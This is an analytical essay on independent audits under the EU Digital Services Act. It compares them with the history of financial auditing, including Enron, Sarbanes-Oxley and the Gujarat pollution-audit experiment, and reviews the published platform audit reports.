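# Financial auditing as a precedent for audits under the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

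## The argument of the 2024 paper and how a platform audit works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 regulation of online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, which are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated under the Act. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) argued that this duty creates a market for auditing algorithms, and that the law describes the work so loosely that whoever wins the market will decide what counts as an audit. They expected the established accounting firms to win it.

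Those firms are the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their traditional business is auditing company accounts. A company's managers write the accounts, but the shareholders and lenders who rely on them cannot inspect the books, so an outside firm examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain serious misstatements. In 2017, 497 of the companies in the S&P 500 index used one of the four. Terzis and colleagues take their history of the firms from a book by Ian Gow and Stuart Kells. The founders of what became Deloitte and PwC helped write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868, which prescribed a type of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and both firms became major railway auditors. For more than a century, the profession has also fought off laws on how it should audit, insisting on its own judgement. Terzis and colleagues see the DSA bringing back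 this combination of a legal duty to buy an audit and wide freedom for auditors over its content.

The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It compares the DSA, and the Commission's detailed rules for DSA audits, with the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children. Its evidence is the legal texts, companies' submissions to the Commission's consultation, and the services that auditors advertise. It examines no finished DSA audit, so its claims about auditors' behaviour are predictions. It mentions the AI Act, the EU's regulation of artificial intelligence, only in passing and does not extend its argument to that Act. It notes that the AI Act requires conformity assessments (checks that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it), but will very rarely require an outside party to do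 them.

### A DSA audit from start to finish

Article 37 of the DSA, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted, requires the audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), called the audit rules here, sets out the procedure.

Suppose the platform is a video service with many teenage users, whose feed comes from a recommender system, the software that picks what each person sees next. Article 34 obliges the platform to assess its systemic risks every year, that is, the broad harms that its design or use may cause. Harm to minors and to mental well-being is on the list, and the platform has to consider how the design of its recommender system affects each risk. The auditor must establish whether the platform did this diligently. (Whether it then did enough about the risks is a separate obligation, with a separate verdict.)

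The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It must check beforehand that the auditor is independent and competent, and it may hire several organisations or let a main auditor subcontract specialised work, such as analysing the recommender system. The platform and auditor sign an agreement, annexed to the audit report, that lists the obligations under audit, the timetable, the channels for requesting data and a way of settling disputes. A newly designated platform has four months before its duties begin, and its auditor must complete the first report within a year after that. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission designated ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, so their first audit reports would be due around the end of 2027.

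Before the auditor begins, the platform provides a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses, as Article 5(1)(a) of the audit rules requires. A benchmark is the standard for deciding whether an obligation has been met. The DSA does not specify what makes an assessment of a video feed diligent, so the platform has to. Its benchmarks might be that staff rated the likelihood and severity of each harm to minors, that a child-safety specialist reviewed the ratings, and that senior management approved the result before the deadline. The platform's compliance function, an internal unit that the DSA requires, probably does the drafting. It also handles the platform's side of the audit.

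The auditor then assesses how it could reach a wrong verdict. The nature of the service may make a breach likely, the platform's controls may fail to catch an error, or the auditor may miss one. Based on these risks, the auditor sets its criteria, decides how large a deviation must be to change the verdict, and collects evidence. It must test the platform's internal controls and analyse information on every obligation. For the risk assessment, Article 13 of the audit rules also requires the auditor to examine how the platform identified each risk, how it weighed probability and severity, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, in this case teenagers.

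An auditor could test the recommender itself, for example by opening accounts posing as fourteen-year-olds and recording what the feed shows them. Article 10(5)(c) requires such tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary. Under recital 30, part of the explanatory preamble to the rules, audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for instance in a simulated environment or by collecting data from the live service. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles. Under the articles alone, an auditor who is satisfied with the paperwork seems free to reach a verdict without ever running the recommender.

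The auditor gives an audit conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each obligation, then combines these conclusions into an overall audit opinion on the same scale. A single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends measures and a timetable, and the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that either sets out what it will do or justifies doing something else. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform must publish it along with the implementation report and the underlying risk assessment. It may redact confidential passages, but regulators receive the full version. The latest of these documents were being published at the end of 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

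In Britain, by contrast, the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a "skilled person's report" on a single company when it suspects a breach or wants to understand a risk. Ofcom names the skilled person or approves the company's nominee, and it expects to reserve the tool for more serious cases. Nobody would therefore examine the video platform's feed in this way until Ofcom had become worried about it, but Ofcom would then set the question, whereas under the DSA the platform and its auditor work it out between them. Terzis and colleagues are not much happier with the British model, because the Act contains little about the skilled person's independence and a great deal depends on which cases Ofcom pursues.

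### Who sets the benchmarks

Terzis and colleagues contradict themselves on who sets the benchmarks. They first write that the audited platform formulates them, citing Article 5(1)(a) of the audit rules, and then that the primary responsibility lies with the auditor. Under the rules, the platform sets them. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the benchmarks that the platform itself uses, and Article 10(2)(a) requires the auditor to define its criteria "on the basis of" what the platform sent. Recital 22 protects the auditor's freedom to design its methods without the platform's influence, but the next sentence again ties the criteria to the platform's benchmarks.

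Deloitte read the final text the same way in a briefing for platforms. It noted that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, as many audit providers and platforms had asked in the consultation. This complicates the paper's thesis a little, because auditors were lobbying for less discretion, at least over the audit criteria, and the power they gave up went to their clients. Financial auditing has no real equivalent, because a company chooses among accounting methods within standards that somebody else wrote.

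Suppose the video platform's benchmark was a specialist's review of the ratings, and the auditor thinks this benchmark is too low because the platform should have measured what teenagers' feeds contain. If the auditor still finds the platform compliant, its conclusion under Article 8 of the audit rules is "positive with comments", which is a pass with the criticism included in the report. Recital 16 goes further and refers to compliance "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider". Deloitte told platforms they could explore with their chosen auditor what kind of remark it would make, and when.

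The articles do not rule out a stricter reading. Article 8 defines a positive conclusion as compliance with the *obligation*, and Article 13 has the auditor assess whether the platform identified its risks appropriately. An auditor could therefore decide that a benchmark was too weak for meeting it to count as diligence, and reach a negative conclusion. That would take courage, though, given recital 16 and a client that has done everything it set out to do.

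Terzis and colleagues worry most that platform and auditor will adjust the benchmarks between them over several years, which they call "benchmark-as-we-go". They also fear that platforms will shop for auditors with easy benchmarks. But the benchmarks come from the platforms, so platforms are more likely to be tempted to shop for an auditor who makes few remarks. The paper sees only one opening for outsiders, which is the auditor's freedom to draw on external sources when writing its comments. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the audit rules also direct auditors to the Commission's guidelines and to other platforms' audit reports, and allow them to use published work by researchers with special access to platform data. These sources may improve an auditor's judgement, but they do not give outsiders, such as a children's charity, any right to propose or contest a benchmark.

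### Reasonable assurance about open questions

The auditor must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, a term from financial auditing. The audit rules define it as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance that rests on sufficient and appropriate evidence, and they attach no number to it. Terzis and colleagues list the familiar reasons why a financial audit can't give absolute assurance: auditors look at samples, some figures are estimates that later events can prove wrong, clever fraud is hard to spot, and a complete check would cost too much.

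Some DSA obligations suit this kind of audit well enough. Platforms must publish figures on their content moderation, and an auditor can check those figures against a sample of decisions. The video platform's assessment of its feed does not suit it, because the auditor must judge how likely the recommender is to worsen the mental health of some fourteen-year-olds, how bad that would be, and whether the platform considered the risk carefully enough. Two competent auditors could disagree about all of this without either having made an error, and no larger sample would settle the disagreement. Booking.com made a similar point to the Commission, objecting that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. Google warned that different auditors would apply the standard inconsistently.

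Terzis and colleagues share the diagnosis but not the companies' unhappiness with a demanding standard. Accountants know what "reasonable assurance" requires because they share training, methods and habits, many of them proprietary, and Gow and Kells write that such terms "border on nonsense" to anyone else. When the term is applied to social questions, its meaning depends on the habits of whichever profession does the work. An honest audit of the teenage feed would need methods designed for that feed, but the profession's strength is in procedures it can repeat for every client. Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to fall back on those procedures, confirming that a risk register exists and that the right people signed it. They do not object to professional judgement if auditors disclose their assumptions, but they see little in the DSA that would push auditors to do so.

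The prediction may underestimate the regulation. Under Recital 24 of the audit rules, which concerns the separate duty to protect minors, auditors should understand how young people use the service and assess whether its age checks are effective. An auditor cannot do that by checking signatures on a risk register. Still, these instructions tell auditors what to ask but don't specify how good an answer must be before they may claim reasonable assurance, and the authors are right that the profession will have to fill that gap.

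### Leaving things out

An auditor can also decline to answer a question that is too hard. Under Article 37(5), an auditor who was "unable to audit certain specific elements" or to express an opinion need only explain the circumstances and the reasons in the report. Accountants call a statement that gives no opinion a disclaimer. Terzis and colleagues regard the provision as a pressure valve. Auditors want repeatable procedures, but under the DSA they face value-laden questions, and Article 37(5) lets them set those questions aside as impossible to audit. For the video platform, the auditor might confirm that the risk assessment was on time and covered every listed category, but decline to judge the more important question of whether it dealt adequately with teenagers' mental health.

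A provision like this is hard to avoid, because a platform may have replaced the system in question or failed to keep its records, and a disclaimer is better than a made-up conclusion. The disclaimer is also public, so anyone who reads the report closely can see the gap, but the overall opinion may hide it. Under Article 8(6) of the audit rules, the overall opinion is "positive with comments" when at least one conclusion carries comments and none is negative. Read literally, this lets the auditor reach no conclusion on the hardest duty in the DSA and still give the platform a favourable overall opinion.

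### Three possible futures

Terzis and colleagues sketch three ways the market could develop, an exercise they admit is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps oversimplified. In one, the Big Four dominate. They buy the start-ups that test AI models, negotiate benchmarks and methods with their clients, and add algorithm audits to their services, while researchers and civil society groups learn little about the audited systems.

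In another scenario, venture-funded start-ups outpace the Big Four and offer platforms a choice of audit methods. The start-ups would bring technical skill, but the authors doubt that they would be independent. A start-up that has to show investors a healthy balance sheet needs repeat clients, and the measures society uses to judge algorithms would grow out of those commercial relationships.

The 2024 paper plainly prefers a future in which non-profit auditors come out of universities and open-source communities. They would use peer-reviewed methods and pass their audit fees on to other non-profit organisations, so that no auditor's finances depended on the company it was auditing. Platforms would hire them for their scholarly reputation. This is the least developed of the paper's three futures. Platforms would be free to choose their auditors, and the only reason the paper gives for choosing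 the ones most likely to embarrass them is that doing so would look responsible.

Terzis and colleagues think the Big Four's dominance is the most likely outcome, and in 2024 there were some early signs of it. All four firms were advertising products for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, Deloitte had partnered with the start-up Chatterbox Labs, and the final audit rules, unlike the draft, stated that a firm that audits a platform's accounts may also carry out its DSA audit. The advertising and partnership show that the firms wanted the work, but they are weaker evidence than contracts. Rivals, including the start-ups Holistic AI and BABL AI, were also already selling audit services. The three futures could coexist, because the rules on subcontracting allow a Big Four firm to sign the report and hire a start-up or a university team to examine the recommender system. Terzis and colleagues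 doubt that a subcontractor's negative findings would always appear in the final report.

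## The record of financial auditing on who chooses and pays the auditor

A company chooses and pays its auditor, while the shareholders and lenders who rely on the audit opinion have little practical say in who gives it. A strict auditor may lose the client, and the investors it protected will rarely learn what losses they avoided. Even an honest auditor can favour the client, because accounts depend on many judgements, such as how much a struggling customer will repay, and the auditor can find a respectable reason to resolve each one in the client's favour. Under the DSA, the audited company likewise chooses and pays its auditor, while users and regulators rely on the audit.

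The usual defense of letting companies choose and pay their auditors is that auditors have a reputation to protect. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a firm with many clients would risk losing them all if it compromised an audit to please one, so the largest firms should be the most independent. Yet Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's misstated accounts.

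### How four firms came to audit almost every large company

The railway story that Terzis and colleagues take from Gow and Kells contains some errors. The founder they call James Deloitte was William Welch Deloitte. The Regulation of Railways Act 1868 prescribed the "double account" format, which separates money spent on building a railway from the results of running it. The paper calls this double-entry accounting, a different and centuries-older method. Deloitte had audited the Great Western Railway since 1849, so the Act cannot have made him a railway auditor, although a compulsory format presumably brought specialists like him more work.

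Britain made audits compulsory for registered companies in 1900, and the United States required audited accounts from companies offering securities to the public in 1933. While debating the US requirement, senators considered giving the work to government auditors. Arthur Carter, who spoke for New York's accountants, opposed the idea, and when a senator asked who audited the auditors, he replied, "Our conscience." Congress left the work to private firms that the companies would hire.

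Mergers reduced eight large firms in the late 1980s to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left four. The paper reports that these four had 497 of the S&P 500 as clients in 2017, which is consistent with more recent data. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the companies they audited made up about 80% of the market value of US-listed firms at the end of 2025. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards for decades but lost that power over listed companies in 2002, because of Enron, so the claim that the profession fought off rules on method for over a century is only partly right.

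### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Andersen had audited Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, since the company was created in 1985. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing since the mid-1990s, so as outside auditor it was relying partly on its own checks.

Enron reported profits it had not really earned and kept debt off its balance sheet by trading with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and with similar vehicles. Accounting rules allowed a company to leave such a vehicle out of its accounts if, among other conditions, outsiders had put up at least 3% of the capital. One vehicle, Chewco, failed that test. Others promised to cover losses on Enron's investments, but their ability to pay depended largely on the value of Enron's own shares. In February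 2002, a committee of Enron's board led by William Powers reported that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its normal audit fee. Andersen had then approved the resulting accounts.

Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001, senior partners had met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they decided to keep it. An internal email about the meeting recorded their view that fees could reach $100 million a year.

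In October 2001 Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and in November it reduced its reported profits since 1997 by about $586 million. It filed for bankruptcy in December. By then, staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents after learning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was asking questions. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after Andersen's audit practice had closed.

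Enron's fees were roughly half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen should have been willing to lose them. But Enron mattered far more to the people who made the decisions. David Duncan, the partner in charge, had built his career on the account, and Enron was a very important client for the Houston office, while the reputation at stake belonged to the whole firm. The consulting fees do not fully explain Andersen's conduct, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year.

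### What lawmakers changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. The lead partner must hand the audit to another partner after five years. Independent directors on the board's audit committee now hire the auditor and agree on its fee, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms for bad ones. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

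The EU's 2014 reform, which took effect in 2016, covers listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans auditors from providing certain services to the companies they audit and caps fees for permitted consulting at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. It also requires companies to change their audit firm, not just the partner, normally after ten years at most. Member states may extend this limit to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to tender.

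In a 2010 consultation paper, the European Commission raised the possibility that a third party, perhaps a regulator, could appoint and pay the auditor. Its formal proposal a year later dropped that idea but would have required companies to change audit firms after six years and forced the largest firms to separate auditing from consulting. Parliament and the member states adopted weaker rules. In both the EU and the United States, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

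### Whether audits got better

There is decent evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect these auditors, while others, including China's at the time, refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Because governments decided on access, the result is hard to attribute to good auditors volunteering for inspection, although the countries may have differed in other ways.

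Companies also correct their accounts less often than they used to. The research firm Audit Analytics counted more than 1,700 restatements by US-listed companies in 2006 and fewer than 500 in 2019. The decline probably reflects better accounts, at least in part, but errors that auditors miss may never lead to a restatement.

The PCAOB's inspections offer a more direct measure. Inspectors pick audits mostly by risk and record a serious deficiency where the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

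| US firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the Big Four together, the rate fell from 26% to 8%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The combined rate has fluctuated over a longer period. It was only 12% in 2020 and more than doubled over the next two years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. But Jha reports that the rate for the big networks' firms outside the United States rose slightly in 2025, from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the three-year average rate of findings rose from 30% to 33% in a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions.

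In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years at the PCAOB, doubts the American figures. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, and chance cannot plausibly explain a drop to 8%. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the dates of the final reports on the four firms span nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings at the firms' request, but admits that this is speculation. However, the PCAOB's acting chair announced improved preliminary results for 2025 before the current chair took office in February 2026, so the new leadership cannot have invented the improvement, though it could have enlarged it. The current chair said in October that the PCAOB was still working out the causes.

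The suspicion arises because the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has had a bad two years. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, and it survived only because the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of its board members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*). It has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Enforcement also fell sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the previous chair left in July and five in the rest of the year. In August 2026 the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB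 reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB still inspects audits, and its staff examined parts of 780 in 2025. But its independence from the industry now depends a good deal on who runs the SEC.

Even so, the case for the reforms is fairly strong. Auditors can no longer sell a client the range of services that Andersen sold Enron, inspectors from outside the profession read their files, and the published inspection results embarrass firms into spending money on quality. It is harder to say whether auditors have become less deferential to clients, because inspectors count a missing test as a deficiency whether the auditor skipped it to please the client or because the team was tired. Auditors also still miss large frauds. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist, after EY had approved its accounts for about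 a decade.

Auditors can also fail for reasons that have little to do with who pays them. In November 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) fined BDO, whose network also supplies X's current DSA auditor, £6.5 million, reduced to £5.85 million for settling. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, describes this as a fine for faking audit evidence. According to the FRC (2025), one senior manager invented evidence and pasted partners' signatures into audit reports between 2015 and 2019, two partners failed to supervise the manager, and BDO responded inadequately to internal warnings. The firm later investigated for 15 months and gave the regulator its findings. In May 2026 BDO received another penalty, £2 million before reductions, over its audit of NMCN's 2019 accounts, in which the FRC's *Sanctions against BDO LLP and Geraint Jones* (2026) records "numerous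 and pervasive breaches". These cases are an argument for inspecting auditors even when nobody suspects them of favouring a client.

### Taking the choice away from the client

Having the client pay the auditor is one of several ways to arrange an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems across American industries and found a wide range of arrangements. Private firms check the safety of children's toys, for example, while public agencies inspect nursing homes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the cleanest test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor, which involved pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

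Gujarat already required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers took 473 of these plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. Instead of letting these plants choose their auditors, the researchers assigned them at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

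Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually above it. Many auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and firms that reported honestly under the new rules kept underreporting pollution under the old ones. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

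This experiment is much better evidence than Enron because the researchers changed the arrangement and observed the effect on behaviour. But they changed several things at once. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, and some of the old fees would hardly have covered a proper set of measurements. So the experiment shows that the package works, but not how much random assignment would achieve alone.

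The EU could copy part of the package fairly easily. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, and a similar fee could fund auditors assigned by the Commission. Re-checking the auditors' work would be harder. A second team could re-count a sample of content moderation decisions, as the engineers re-measured smoke, but it could not settle a disagreement over the risks to teenagers.

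### The DSA's independence rules

Article 37(3) of the DSA adopts several of the reforms made to financial auditing, and the rule on consulting is the one it narrows most. An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the twelve months before the audit, and must commit not to sell them for twelve months afterwards. Recital 8 of the audit rules gives software, consultancy, training and content moderation as examples. The EU's rules for financial audits forbid a list of services outright and cap the fees for the rest. The DSA has no cap, so a firm could audit the video platform's feed and earn several times as much advising its parent company on tax.

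The DSA looks stricter on rotation, because an auditor must leave after ten consecutive years and a tender cannot extend the limit. But the first audits only appeared in 2024, so the limit will not force any auditor out until the 2030s. It also counts only years spent on DSA audits. EY has audited the accounts of Google's parent company since 1999, but those years did not count towards the limit when it took on the DSA audit of Google Search.

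The last sentence of recital 8 permits that combination. There is a sensible case for it, since the auditor already knows the company's systems, and excluding one of the Big Four would remove a large part of the market. But it also makes the client more valuable to the auditor, which could lose two audits if it upsets the platform. Terzis and colleagues ask whether PwC or EY would think twice before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems, which is a fair question after Enron.

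The ban on fees that depend on the result offers limited protection, because a platform doesn't need to pay extra for a positive opinion when it can hire a different auditor the next year. Under EU law on financial auditing, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures. The DSA has no such protection, and X replaced its first auditor, which had been critical, after a single round. Nor does the DSA require independent directors to choose the auditor. Under Article 41, the compliance officers who supervise the platform's side of the audit also help to manage the risks being audited.

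Subcontracting extends the same problem to the people the auditor hires. The platform must make sure that every subcontractor is independent, but Terzis and colleagues point out that it will get its information about them mainly from the lead auditor. A university team hired to test the platform's recommender system would depend on the lead auditor for its next job. The lead auditor might also lack the skill to judge the team's work. Lead firms already have this difficulty in group audits of multinational companies, even though they are supervising other accountants.

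Nobody inspects DSA auditors in the way the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. The Commission can demand information from a DSA auditor, but no public body registers these auditors, examines a sample of their files every year or can ban a firm from the work. National audit regulators were set up to oversee audits of accounts, and the EU's transparency rules for financial auditors do not cover algorithm audits. Congress did roughly the same in 1933, when it required audits without creating a body to inspect the auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that any law requiring audits of AI systems should put the auditors under government oversight, as the United States did for auditors of accounts after Enron.

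### How far accounts resemble platforms

Enron and its aftermath are a limited guide to the DSA, partly because accountants have settled standards. Chewco had less than 3% outside capital and so failed a test that existed before the audit began, which allowed investigators to show that the accounts were wrong. If a DSA auditor accepts a thin assessment of teenage mental health, there is no comparable threshold to show that the auditor was wrong. This makes a lenient verdict easier to defend, and so probably makes the client's influence more dangerous than it is in financial auditing.

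False accounts also tend to be discovered eventually, because a company cannot pay its bills with cash it doesn't have, whereas a platform can underestimate a harm for years and remain solvent. The Commission may investigate and contradict the auditor, which gives auditors some reason to be careful, but it has to open a case first.

Investors can also sue. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks that had helped with its transactions, and $72.5 million from what remained of Andersen. The threat is weaker in Britain, where the House of Lords held in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that auditors ordinarily owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, so an individual who buys shares relying on the accounts usually cannot claim. Still, shareholders have money at stake and can measure their losses. The DSA allows users to seek compensation from a platform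 that breaks its obligations, but gives them no claim against the auditor. A fifteen-year-old harmed by a video feed would also struggle to show that an audit report had made any difference.

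## What the published platform audits show

Since Terzis and colleagues made their predictions, platforms have released two rounds of audit reports, in late 2024 and late 2025, and part of a third. Terzis and colleagues were right about the market. EY audited ten of the first 19 platforms, Deloitte four and KPMG three. (Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counts nine for EY but names ten clients.) X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired the start-up Holistic AI. No university or non-profit auditor won a contract.

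Albert found that only two of these platforms changed auditor in the second round. X moved to BDO, and AliExpress moved from KPMG to FTI. According to Scott and Jahangir, some of the 2026 reports were still missing on 1 December, so a full count for that year is not yet possible. FTI has kept at least one client from 2025, Pornhub.

### Better conclusions, negative opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' conclusions in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is assessing its own industry, but anyone can repeat the count from the published reports. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet 19 of the 23 platforms that published reports in 2025 received a negative overall opinion, about the same share as the year before.

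Both can be true because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, and each audit contains dozens of conclusions. BDO's audit of X covered 75 obligations. If each had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others, a platform would have no negative conclusions about one time in a hundred. In practice, negative conclusions are concentrated among weaker platforms, so more platforms than that avoid them entirely. Still, compliance could improve a great deal before most overall opinions changed.

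The improvement is also a little smaller than it looks. KPMG's three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Replacing a negative conclusion with a disclaimer therefore improves the statistics. X had nine negative conclusions in 2024 and none in 2025, when its new auditor declined to judge ten provisions.

These results do not fit a simple story of audit capture, in which auditors serve the companies that pay them instead of the people who rely on the audit. Captured auditors should produce clean reports, and these auditors told most of their clients that they had broken the law. But the negative conclusions are very unevenly spread, as KPMG's figures for 2025 show:

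| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what was decided (Art. 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing content moderation figures (Art. 15(1)) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Protecting minors (Art. 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Reducing systemic risks (Art. 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Assessing systemic risks (Art. 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |

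An auditor can use a sample of dated messages to check whether a platform answered the people who reported content. Risk assessments are harder to check, and the auditors mostly wrote comments on them. Albert found the first round's comments vague and procedural. For instance, the audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none identified a feature that should have had one.

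This looks more like auditors falling back on repeatable procedures, as the paper predicted, than auditors selling favorable verdicts. But the two are hard to tell apart, because an auditor who wanted to keep a client happy would also be strict about late notifications, which are cheap to fix, and lenient about the recommender system, which earns the money.

The overall opinion is a poor guide to how safe a platform is. The only fully positive result in 2025 went to Stripchat, a pornography site. (KPMG inferred it from the separate conclusions, because the report gave no overall opinion.) In May 2025 the Commission had opened proceedings against Stripchat and three other pornography sites over the protection of minors (Lacourt, *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*, 2025). In March 2026 it charged all four with breaches, on the preliminary finding that page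 blurring and content warnings did not keep children out (The Star, *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines*, 2026). Snapchat's audit had also contained no negative conclusion, but the Commission criticised the platform over age limits on the same day (Shelton, *Online porn sites putting kids' safety at risk, EU says*, 2026).

Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of them in 2025. Holistic AI was the auditor in both years. Part of the increase may come from how KPMG counted the conclusions, because Holistic AI judged whole articles of the DSA and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation within the article.

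### X and its two auditors

The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over systemic risk, when FTI carried out X's first audit. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but did not produce it.

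FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safeguard. Under the policy, borderline posts stay up but fewer people see them. FTI thought that leaving the posts up could also create risks, and that X should have assessed both effects.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. In March 2025, X signed an engagement letter with BDO.

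BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* gives 51 obligations a positive conclusion, with or without comments. For another 14, nothing had happened during the year that BDO could test, so it looked only at the design of X's procedures. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten provisions because the Commission was investigating them. These included the duties on which FTI had failed X, as well as the rules on manipulative design and the public advertising archive. Within days of the report's publication, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving its verification badges and advertising archive.

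BDO gave X a negative overall opinion only because of the ten gaps, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". BDO had reached no negative conclusion, so the audit rules did not require a negative overall opinion. Faced with the same problem, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The rules seem to allow auditors to skip the hardest questions and still give a favourable overall opinion, but the auditors did not do so in these three cases. Anyone who reads only the word "negative", however, will wrongly assume that BDO found X in breach of something.

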